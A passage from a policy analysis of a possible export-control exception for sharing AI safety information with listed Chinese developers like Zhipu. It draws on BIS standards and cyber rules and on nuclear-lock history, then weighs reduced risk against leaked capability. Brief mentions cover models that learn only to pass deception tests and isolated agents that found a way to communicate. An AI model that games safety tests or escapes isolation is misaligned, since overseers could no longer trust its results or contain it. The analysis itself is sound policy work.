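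An exception could matter more for private advice about public work. Suppose Zhipu's engineers run Chen and colleagues' code on a newer GLM model and find that the remedy for deception fails. They email a university researcher in California to ask why. The paper and code need no licence, but the researcher's reply probably would need one, because it would be unpublished technical help for a company on the Entity List. Unlike Anthropic, the researcher has no product to protect. The researcher could avoid needing a licence by answering on a public forum, but only if Zhipu were willing to let its competitors read about its model's faults.

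## Two narrow exceptions already in the rules: standards work and cyber incidents

BIS has twice dealt with a problem like that of the researcher who can't privately answer Zhipu's email. Both times, an export control could have stopped people from sharing information that the US government wanted them to share, so BIS wrote a narrow exception. One exception covers work on technical standards, and the other covers software flaws and cyberattacks. BIS didn't write either with AI safety in mind, though the standards exception may already cover some AI safety work.

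### Standards meetings after Huawei's listing

Technical standards are shared specifications, such as those that let phones from different makers use the same 5G network. Engineers from competing companies write them together and often describe unpublished technology to each other. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. After that, US engineers didn't know whether they needed a licence to speak in a meeting that a Huawei engineer attended.

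BIS's first response, within a week, was a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards. In August 2019 it dropped the 5G provision because it thought the existing rules were enough, and posted an advisory opinion on when information shared in standards work counts as published. It withdrew the opinion ten months later. An advisory opinion could not waive Huawei's licence requirement, and some of what engineers share in standards meetings isn't public.

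BIS replaced the opinion with a rule, *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020). It then rewrote the rule twice, in *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) and *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (July 2024). The Trump administration issued the first version and the Biden administration issued the other two, so the idea has had support from both parties.

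| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted activity | Contributing to a "standard" in a "standards organization" | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard that participants intend to publish | The same, but the standard can be mandatory or already public |
| Material | Technology that is EAR99, or on the control list only for anti-terrorism reasons | Also software at those levels, and some cryptography | Same as 2022 |
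| Recipients | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Organisations on the Entity List, with gaps | Anyone |
| Legal effect | No licence needed because of the listing | No licence needed because of the listing | Outside the EAR |

BIS received 22 relevant comments on the 2020 rule, mostly from industry associations and standards organisations. The commenters generally supported the rule, but most said companies were still unsure what it allowed. Eight pointed out that other listed companies also took part in standards work. In some international bodies, participants declare which country they represent but not who employs them, so a US engineer might not know that a listed company was taking part. Checking a body's members once was not enough either, because BIS could list another one at any time.

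BIS had borrowed its definitions from a White House budget office circular on how federal agencies use standards, and commenters found them unclear too. They couldn't tell whether a "standards organization" included industry consortia or bodies that run certification programmes. They also asked whether testing a product against a finished standard counted as work on that standard.

In 2022 BIS defined a "standards-related activity" instead of a standards organisation, and the activity now included revising, interpreting and implementing a standard as well as writing one. A standard was any document that sets out rules, guidelines or technical characteristics "for common and repeated use". BIS added software to the exception because engineers often share code to show how a proposal would perform. Participants had to intend to publish the standard, but they didn't have to publish everything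 they told each other while writing it.

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2023) said the 2022 rule "effectively addresses" its concerns. Six of the nine relevant comments BIS received disagreed. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. The rule lifted only the licence requirement that came from a listing under one section of the EAR. Since June 2020, BIS had listed more than 400 organisations with requirements based on other sections, and separate restrictions on military users still applied. TIA's members mainly sell telecoms equipment, so permission to meet Huawei may have solved most of their problem.

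Commenters also objected to the condition that a standard be voluntary, because governments sometimes make voluntary standards compulsory, as they do with international aircraft standards. Others wanted to be sure they could keep working on a standard after its publication.

BIS accepted both points in 2024 and removed standards work from the EAR, so a US engineer no longer had to find out who else was taking part. But its definition still covered only work on standards. One organisation had complained that it was missing urgent news about cyber incidents because exchanging such news didn't count as standards work. Under the 2024 text, a warning shared among members would still not qualify unless it helped them write or apply a standard.

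### Participation and abuse

According to BIS, US companies had "stopped sharing information and data" in international standards bodies, and some bodies came to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet. These claims rest largely on comments from companies and associations that wanted looser rules. BIS gave no figures for attendance or the number of US proposals, before or after Huawei's listing.

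It also did not measure a recovery. The comments on the 2022 rule suggest that the first two versions had not solved the problem, although one organisation reported less compliance work. The effect of the 2024 version would have appeared only later. BIS took comments on that version until 16 September 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants*.

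BIS reported no abuse of the exception when it explained the 2022 and 2024 changes, and it probably would not have widened the exception both times if it had known of serious leaks. But it would have had difficulty finding any, because companies using the first two versions had to keep records but did not have to tell BIS each time they used the exception. The 2024 rule seems to have removed the record-keeping duty as well, since that duty applies to items subject to the EAR.

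Officials therefore have little to help them judge whether a safety exception would leak capability. Five years of standards rules produced good evidence that companies dislike uncertainty, but almost none about what Huawei learned.

### Why security researchers objected

The cyber rules began in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added controls on "intrusion software", which is, roughly, software that gets past a computer's defences. The controls covered tools for delivering and directing such software and the technology for developing it.

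BIS published a draft of the US version in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Researchers worried because someone who reports a flaw often has to explain how to exploit it, so that the software's maker can reproduce and fix it. The same explanation can help a person write intrusion software. Under the draft, an American who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have had to wait for a licence to report it, while attackers were free to use it. According to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters thought the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Many also complained that the draft covered more products than intended and required too many licences for ordinary security work.

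Instead of amending the draft, the United States went back to the other Wassenaar countries in 2016 and 2017 and persuaded them to change the control itself. BIS adopted the new version in October 2021, delayed its start until March 2022 and revised it that May.

### How the cyber rules work

The rules use two definitions:

- **Vulnerability disclosure** is identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
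- **Cyber incident response** is exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people or organisations responsible for dealing with it.

A note in the Commerce Control List excludes technology exchanged for either purpose from the entry on intrusion software, regardless of who receives it. A separate license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), allows exports of the tools themselves under stricter conditions.

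Suppose a US security firm finds a flaw in a Chinese company's office software. The firm can send the company a written explanation, including how to exploit the flaw, because the note excludes the explanation from the intrusion software entry. If the company can't reproduce the attack, the firm can use ACE to send a controlled tool that delivers it. ACE generally excludes private companies in China, but it makes exceptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and for US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and civilian medical institutions.

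ACE excludes government users in China and many other countries, even for vulnerability disclosure. If a Chinese ministry has to repair its own copy of the software, the firm can send the ministry the explanation but can't use ACE to send the tool. ACE also excludes all users in a few heavily sanctioned countries, and nobody can use it if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

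BIS defined government users broadly, including government-run research institutes and anyone acting on a government's behalf. After some of the 12 commenters on the 2021 rule called the definition vague, BIS added a list of seven types of user, as Mondaq's *BIS Revises Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Used for Malicious Cyber Activity* describes. Some partly state-owned utilities and transport services count. BIS made limited allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan, including for their national incident-response teams, but none for China's team.

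One company warned that having to check people's government ties would discourage work with foreign researchers, including those who report flaws for a reward. According to the Federal Register (2022), BIS kept the check because people working for certain governments might otherwise obtain the tools. The check may achieve less than BIS hopes in China, where companies must report software flaws to the state.

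The exception is also hard to use. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called ACE "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow range of exports. BIS answered many questions in written guidance first issued three weeks after the October 2021 rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*.

BIS made mistakes in the first text. An exporter could have avoided the ban on unauthorised hacking by adding encryption to a tool and sending it under another license exception, so BIS had to copy the ban into that exception. Some wording also let exporters send more to Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan than BIS intended. Anyone drafting a safety exception would therefore have to check it against the rest of the EAR. Otherwise, a developer might, for instance, call a controlled hacking tool part of an evaluation protocol to escape the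 limits in ACE.

The larger limitation for AI developers is that neither part of the cyber rules helps much with Zhipu. The note removes an explanation from one entry on the control list, but the explanation is still subject to the EAR, so Zhipu's listing still applies. A listing normally rules out ACE too. If the flawed software were Zhipu's, the security firm would probably need a licence even for the written explanation. BIS solved this problem for standards but not for security flaws in general, although a flaw in a listed company's product can harm Americans who use the product.

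### Comparing the two

| | Standards work | Software flaws and cyber incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Huawei's listing in 2019, which left US engineers unsure what they could say | The 2013 control on hacking tools, and objections to BIS's 2015 draft |
| Definition | Work on a standard that is public or that participants intend to publish | Exchanges with those responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an incident |
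| Excluded recipients | In 2020, listed companies other than Huawei and its affiliates; since July 2024, nobody | For technology under the note, nobody; for tools under ACE, some sanctioned countries and many government users, including China's |
| Time to write | 13 months from the listing to the first rule, and just over five years to the third | Nearly six and a half years from the draft to the first rule, and seven to the revised one |
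| Revisions | Two | One, after an abandoned draft |

The cyber rules took longer, but the delay did researchers less harm because BIS waited until it had an exclusion for their work before it imposed the control. Standards engineers, by contrast, had to work under a restriction while BIS decided how to exempt them.

A US developer that wants to warn Zhipu is in the same position as the standards engineers, because the restriction already applies. But if BIS ever adds advanced AI models and the information for developing them to the control list, it could follow the cyber example and write an exclusion for specified safety material into the new control, instead of fixing the rule after developers have stopped talking to each other.

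The standards rules also support defining a safety exception by activity. A list of approved safety organisations would probably have the same problems as BIS's definition of a standards organisation, especially as the AI institutes keep changing their names and duties. But a developer sending a memo to one Chinese company knows who will receive it, so the developer has less need than a standards engineer for an exception that covers everyone.

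### What carries over to AI safety

Security researchers already had an established practice that BIS could write into its rules. The person who finds a flaw tells whoever can fix it, and can publish the details once the fix is out. Everyone knows who needs the information and when the work is finished.

Some AI safety information fits this practice. If a US developer finds a particular weakness in a Chinese model's safeguards, the Chinese developer is responsible for fixing it. The same is true if both companies use testing software that lets agents reach the internet. But a general incident alert does not fit well. After the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face had to repair its systems and OpenAI had to contain its agents. Zhipu was responsible for neither, so even a useful warning to Zhipu would not have been incident response as the cyber rules define it.

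Commenters on the cyber rules raised this gap in 2021. They wanted the definitions to cover information that helps prevent incidents as well as information for responding to them. BIS refused to change the text, partly because it believed that much of this information, such as descriptions of attackers' techniques, fell outside the new control. That answer may satisfy a security firm writing to an unlisted company, but a developer writing to Zhipu would probably still need a licence. A safety exception for alerts would need to mention prevention explicitly.

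Alignment findings fit even less well. A software maker can often show that it has fixed a flaw by rerunning the original attack. Rerunning a deception test proves less, because the model may have learned only to pass the test. BIS would have trouble deciding whether a company had shared a finding "for the purpose of resolving" the problem, and the recipient might not know whether the problem had been resolved.

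Publication plays a similar role in the standards rules. BIS can at least check whether a standard was published. Participants also have a reason to hold back their most valuable methods, because they know competitors will read the standard. Much AI safety material could meet a publication requirement, including OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack and many thresholds and alignment findings, but a complete test suite with private tasks could not, and neither could instructions for reproducing a dangerous failure that nobody knows how to fix.

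In support of the standards exception, BIS argued that US companies lose influence over world markets when they miss standards meetings, and that this was a greater threat to national security than releasing "low-level" technology. That argument doesn't apply to a US developer warning Zhipu in private, because the developer gains no such influence. The case for a safety exception has to rest on the harm that Zhipu's models might do, which is closer to the reasoning behind the cyber rules. Some elicitation methods may also be more valuable than the technology BIS had in mind, even if they are legally EAR99.

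The standards exclusion could nevertheless help AI developers without any new rule. BIS asked in 2022 whether it was broad enough for AI standards, and the 2024 definition is not limited to particular industries. If US and Chinese engineers were writing a public standard for testing AI agents, a US company could probably explain its unpublished EAR99 test methods to Zhipu's engineers without a licence, as long as it did so to help write the standard. It might have to leave the tasks out of the published version, as it would for the network attack test described earlier. The standard would have to be available to any interested member of the public. BIS allows membership fees, but a standard that only approved AI companies could read would not count as published.

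The definition also covers applying a finished standard, and BIS confirmed that outsiders can do this work. If a standards body turned the public remedy for deception into a standard procedure, the researcher in California might be able to help Zhipu apply it by private email. BIS has not ruled on a case like this, and it would have good reason to object if somebody wrote a standard mainly to get around the Entity List. Agreeing on a standard usually takes months or years, so the exclusion would help little with an urgent alert.

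## Nuclear weapon safety devices: what the United States shared with rivals

BIS wrote the standards and cyber exceptions mainly for commercial work. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because the United States had to decide whether to make a military rival's arsenal safer. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan to examine why Washington shared some safety technology and withheld the rest.

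### A lock on a warhead

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. The first ones were little more than combination locks built into the firing system. A four-digit lock has 10,000 codes, so a thief trying one every ten seconds could try them all in about 28 hours, and a thief with tools might bypass the lock. Later designs encrypt information that the warhead needs to detonate properly, and some wreck the weapon if anyone tampers with it. Engineers can't simply add such a lock to a finished warhead.

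The United States first wanted PALs for weapons it had stationed with its NATO allies. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The military feared that a lock might jam in a crisis. President Kennedy overruled the military in June 1962 with *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which committed the government to buying the devices for every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, including those held by US forces.

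The same worry applied to Soviet weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders would have killed as many Americans as one following orders, and the United States might have retaliated before learning that the launch was unauthorized.

### Why complexity matters

Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. A country can share a simple device by describing it. Once Soviet engineers know that the Americans put a coded switch in the firing circuit, they can design their own. Sharing a complex device also requires passing on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. An American helping a foreign engineer fit an advanced lock would need to know something about the foreign warhead, and might reveal something about American ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) applies Ding's lesson to AI, arguing that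 sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing secrets.

| Recipient | What the US shared | What it withheld | Legal position | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | The idea of coded locks | Designs and hardware | A public description needed no export permission | Soviet weapons later had locks, but US influence is unproven |
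| Russia, 1990s | Equipment for protecting warheads in transit; technical exchanges on safety | Classified warhead designs | A 1991 US law and a 1994 agreement | Better protection; no publicly confirmed theft of a warhead |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Methods of guarding and accounting for nuclear material | PALs and other warhead safety technology | State Department approval for a narrow programme; officials said a treaty ruled out PALs | Better security at civilian sites, less certain at military ones |
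| Pakistan, after 2001 | Training, detectors, helicopters, night-vision goggles | PALs | Secret funding; officials said the law ruled out PALs | Pakistan says it built its own locks |

### The Soviet Union and Russia

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, so Soviet officials could read about them.

The Soviet case fits Ding's argument well, since the speech shared an idea but no circuit diagrams. It's harder to show that the speech had any effect. The Soviet Union did put coded locks on its nuclear weapons, but its leaders had their own reasons to keep them from disobedient officers, and the idea of a combination lock is easy to come up with.

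Cooperation with Russia went much further. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States feared that someone would steal or sell Soviet nuclear weapons. The Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress had created in 1991 to help secure them, supplied armoured blankets, containers and improved rail cars for moving warheads. In December 1994 the two governments also agreed to exchange unclassified technical information on warhead safety and security.

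In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, describes how the American weapons laboratories worked directly with their Russian counterparts. In Ding's theory, complex safety work needs this kind of direct contact. But Russia was also in turmoil, which gave both governments an urgent reason to cooperate, and Hecker says the two sides met as peers. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054. Russian scientists therefore had less to gain from an American's careless remark than Chinese scientists, whose country had carried out only 45 tests by the usual count. One successful case isn't enough to determine whether trust, urgency or equality mattered most.

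### China

In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and his hosts asked for help with permissive action links (PALs). He took the request to Washington. According to Hecker, Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The legal reason for refusing to give China warhead locks looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested one in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cutoff. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, but a lock for China's own warheads would do neither. US secrecy laws on weapon design would have been a better reason to refuse.

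China asked even though McNaughton had described PALs in public twenty years earlier. His description may not have been enough, as Ding's argument would predict for newer, more complex locks. Or China may have wanted to save itself some work.

By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on safe design. Its warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", so an accidental detonation of the explosives at a single point could cause a significant nuclear explosion. Hecker's group suspected that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links (PALs). Hecker wanted a broad exchange between the American and Chinese laboratories that would start with basic science, build trust, and eventually cover warhead safety.

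The State Department approved contacts with China in July 1994 but limited them to non-proliferation and safeguards, the methods used to track nuclear material and detect its diversion. A committee from at least six agencies supervised the work. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two countries spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. The programme ended the next year, after a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing US warhead designs.

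Hecker's account partly contradicts Ding's. American and Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting each other for years and, Hecker says, got on well. He blames officials and politicians for the failure. If he is right, contact between engineers had begun to build trust that their governments didn't share. Hecker was one of the programme's main advocates, so he had reason to think well of it. Still, his account suggests that Ding's condition may be necessary but isn't sufficient, because a government can stop an exchange even when the engineers are ready for it.

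The fear of leaks had a basis. In 1999, a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, though the panel thought China had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than copy American ones. The joint projects can't have been the source, because they began two years after an informant revealed the loss in 1995, but the dates don't rule out earlier visits. The panel nevertheless recommended assessing the laboratory contacts separately, because they might help with safety.

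Hecker thinks the Chinese scientists were more interested in how US laboratories trained people, checked computer models and designed experiments than in particular facts about warheads. He regards this as a reason not to exaggerate the theft. But knowing how to run a good weapons laboratory is also valuable, and probably stays valuable for longer than those facts. If he is right, the contact that best teaches a safety practice can also teach a rival how to do better research in general, even when nobody reveals a secret.

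By withholding help, the United States also lost its view into China's weapons laboratories, while Russia kept one. Hecker found evidence that Russian and Chinese weapons institutes had worked together since the early 1990s, mostly on weapons science, and were still doing so in 2020.

Later attempts to revive the programme failed over a letter in which China's weapons establishment wanted Washington to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial". The Chinese scientists involved had also suffered damage to their reputations, because people in China believed the accusations. A written safety exception would at least settle the question of legality in advance, which might matter a good deal to an engineer who has to justify an exchange to a hostile committee years later.

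Some work continued at civilian sites, including improvements to the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities before the 2008 Olympics. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) covers a Stanford programme with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020. Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that held unofficial talks outside Beijing in July 2026.

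### Pakistan

The September 2001 attacks made US officials worry about terrorists getting hold of Pakistani nuclear weapons. In November 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help protect the weapons. The programme paid for training and equipment but did not include permissive action links (PALs).

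Officials believed the law prevented the United States from sharing its warhead locks with Pakistan, and some feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the technology. The same fear had led the Clinton administration to refuse China. The Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch" to disable their warheads.

The treaty problem was more serious here than with China. Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so the treaty doesn't count it as a nuclear-weapon state and bans the United States from helping it make weapons. A lawyer could argue that a lock doesn't help anybody make a bomb, but that argument is harder to defend when the lock is part of the bomb. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have code locks designed in Pakistan, but outsiders can't check how well these work.

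The Pakistan case supports Ding's claim that complex devices are difficult to share, but the possibility of a kill switch adds a problem for the recipient. A recipient can build a device itself from a description. If it accepts finished hardware or software from a rival, it has to check for sabotage, and it may not know how.

### What a document can carry

An exception limited to documents would work best for material like McNaughton's speech. Zhipu can learn from an incident alert that supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, or from the reasoning behind a threshold why one success in ten attempts is worrying. A recipient can use either and judge the reasoning for itself without access to the sender's staff or systems.

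A practice such as keeping hundreds of AI agents isolated is harder to share through documents alone. The general precautions fit on a page, but to make them work, engineers have to know how the company's network, testing software and access rules fit together, and which shortcuts its staff take when they are busy. A US engineer could give much better advice after a week inside Zhipu, but would also see much of Zhipu's system and probably talk about how US companies work. A document-only exception would prevent the engineer from disclosing US practices during a visit, but would also lose most of the visit's benefit.

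RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes a similar choice. It uses the PAL case to argue that the United States may want safer competitors, but considers risk-management protocols and incident reporting a safer option than technical cooperation. It also argues that a history of contact between experts makes later cooperation possible. Documents alone would create little contact, but an exception could allow written questions and answers, which would give engineers some contact and leave a record for BIS to inspect.

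AI safety may also need less personal contact than warhead safety. Singapore and South Korea built working tests from a shared description, and the published code for training remedies worked on one of Zhipu's older models. Code contains details that a written explanation leaves out, so it can convey a complex method more fully but can also reveal more than intended. The exception's effect would therefore depend heavily on whether it covered code.

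### Where the comparison fails

A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but some alignment methods make a model more useful. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats safety research and performance research as separate, so that developers can share the first and restrict the second. The history of human feedback training shows that the two often overlap.

The locks also made it easier to station nuclear weapons in more places. Kennedy had halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs), were under way. Better AI safeguards can similarly make a company willing to release a stronger model.

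Other nuclear safety features are closer to the alignment methods that worry export officials. Explosives that are less likely to go off in an accident improve safety, but using them can require redesigning and testing the warhead. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, China carried out a test that, according to a later history cited by Hecker, helped it develop more advanced warheads for missiles that could each carry several. China demonstrated the safer explosives in July 1996, so the scientists' explanation was true, though incomplete. An American who had helped with those tests would have struggled to separate the safety work from the development of more advanced warheads.

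AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns the technology. Governments controlled the nuclear technology in all four cases, and the laboratories did not compete with their foreign counterparts for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies that compete with Chinese developers, so they might not send engineers to Beijing even if BIS allowed it.

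## Reduced risk against leaked capability: the calculation

In each of the nuclear cases, American officials had to weigh a safer foreign arsenal against the secrets they might lose. A safety exception involves the same choice. Several of the numbers in the calculation are guesses, so it can't settle the choice, but it shows which guesses matter.

Call a catastrophe an AI accident or attack that kills thousands of people or does comparable damage. The benefit of sharing is the fall in the yearly chance of one:

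> **Benefit** = yearly chance of a catastrophe at a Chinese developer × chance that the developer lacks the information without the exception × chance that it acts on the information × chance that acting prevents the harm

The cost comes from capability leakage:

> **Cost** = expected months of capability leaked × added yearly risk of a catastrophe for each month leaked

The expected leak, in months of capability, is the chance of a leak times its size, so a 50 percent chance of leaking two months counts as one month. Dividing the reduction in risk from sharing by the expected leak gives the break-even point, which is the most risk each leaked month can add before sharing does more harm than good.

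### Two illustrations

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Chinese developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a 50 percent chance of lacking the relevant safety information. If it gets the information, it has a 40 percent chance of acting on it, and acting has a 50 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. Sharing the information would then reduce the annual risk by the product of these numbers, which is 0.1 percentage points, or on average one catastrophe avoided in a thousand such years.

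An incident alert with a 20 percent chance of leaking one month of capability has an expected leak of 0.2 months, or about six days. If the alert reduces the yearly risk by 0.1 points, it is worth sending unless each leaked month adds more than 0.5 points (0.1 ÷ 0.2) to that risk.

An alignment method with a 60 percent chance of leaking two months has an expected leak of 1.2 months. Its break-even point is 0.1 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.08 points, so the test for this method is six times as strict.

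These points are easier to judge against the whole US lead, which is around seven months. If every month counts equally, the alert is worth sending for anyone who thinks losing the entire lead would add less than 3.5 points of yearly risk. The method is worth sending only if the added risk is below about 0.6 points. Someone who puts the added risk at one point would send the alert and withhold the method.

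### Which number matters most

Halving any of the four numbers used to calculate the benefit halves the result, but some of them could be further off than others.

| Change to the illustration | Benefit, in points | Break-even for the alert | Break-even for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Chance of lacking the information is 10%, not 50% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Chance of acting is 10%, not 40% | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
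| Yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, not 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe is 5%, not 1% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The yearly chance of a catastrophe matters less than the table suggests, because anyone who raises that estimate will usually raise the risk per leaked month too. At the original numbers, the alert fails only if one extra month of Chinese progress lifts the yearly chance from 1 percent to more than 1.5 percent. The method fails at about 1.08 percent. If the danger doubles with every year of progress, one month adds about 0.06 percentage points, and both the alert and the method pass. If it doubles every four months, one month adds 0.19 points, and the method adds more than twice as much risk as it removes.

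That covers only the danger from more capable Chinese models. A smaller US lead might also add to the risk or reduce it, and if it reduced the risk enough, a leak would do no net harm. The added risk per month matters most because it is the only input that could be either positive or negative. It is also the hardest to measure. There is more evidence on the size of the lead, the other routes by which capability leaks, and the chance that a developer acts.

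### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but the second figure doesn't directly measure the gap between Chinese and US models.

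The four months corresponded to eight points on the index. By Epoch AI's count, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, so eight points represent nearly seven months of progress. Part of the mismatch is probably because developers release models weeks or months apart, which makes the best score rise in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines for this reason.

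Hacking ability bears more directly on catastrophe than average performance across subjects. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire, the former official, interprets the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 as showing a gap of about six months, although the text of the assessment contains no figure in months.

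The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, while the results DeepSeek chose to report implied about two. The newest estimate suggests the gap is widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites an Epoch figure of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and warns that the gap could reach nine months.

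Other measures suggest near parity. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. A small percentage gap can still represent several months of progress. On Epoch's index, 3 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is just under five points, or about four months.

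Kimi K3 shows how much the gap depends on the task. In July it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later the two governments reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models at hacking.

All these figures are based on models' public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. A range of four to nine months covers most of the estimates.

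A leak that advanced a developer by one month would be hard to detect in such data, because a month of progress equals 1.2 points on Epoch's index and the uncertainty range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 spans 11 points, from 148 to 159.

The gap also helps determine whether Chinese developers urgently needed a warning after the Hugging Face attack. If they trail by four to seven months in hacking, they would match OpenAI's July agents between November 2026 and February 2027. By then the August reports would have been public for at least two months. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in US hacking ability, so Chinese developers could take longer to catch up.

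For an alert like that one, 50 percent is too high an estimate of the chance of lacking the information. An exception could have filled a gap of at most 37 days, about a tenth of a year. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, the benefit falls to 0.02 points. The 50 percent estimate is more plausible for a near miss that the US developer would otherwise never publish.

### What already leaks

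On 8 September 2026, US law enforcement and intelligence officials accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious" distillation "at an industrial scale". The companies allegedly trained their models on answers from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the officials thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. According to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*, the officials' advisory also named Zhipu, under its brand Z.ai, and described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

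The companies' own reports give some idea of the scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. ChinaTalk puts a later Alibaba campaign, aimed at software engineering and long tasks, at 151 million interactions.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had claimed that many US companies distil Chinese models too, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims, since the usage records belong to companies that compete with each other. The ministry also defended distillation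 as common practice, which suggests that the dispute is partly about whether distillation is legitimate.

According to ChinaTalk, the leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Judging by how abilities have grown with computing power, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates, on little evidence, that Chinese developers recover 6.5 of those months by copying US models through distillation. The alert's expected leak of 0.2 months is 3 percent of those 6.5 months, and the method's 1.2 months is 18 percent.

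Ideas also spread without copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Knowing that something is possible can lead rivals to try it, and an incident alert can reveal that it is possible. Epoch doubts that such effects are large enough to close the gap.

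Existing leaks give supporters of an exception only a weak argument that a few more days of leakage hardly matter, because a leaked month does the same harm however many came before it. Existing leaks reduce the harm of a new one only if the recipient would soon have obtained the same thing anyway. Distillation could give Zhipu some of the commercial value of an alignment method, since a model can learn to follow instructions from another model's answers, but it wouldn't show Zhipu how to isolate its test agents.

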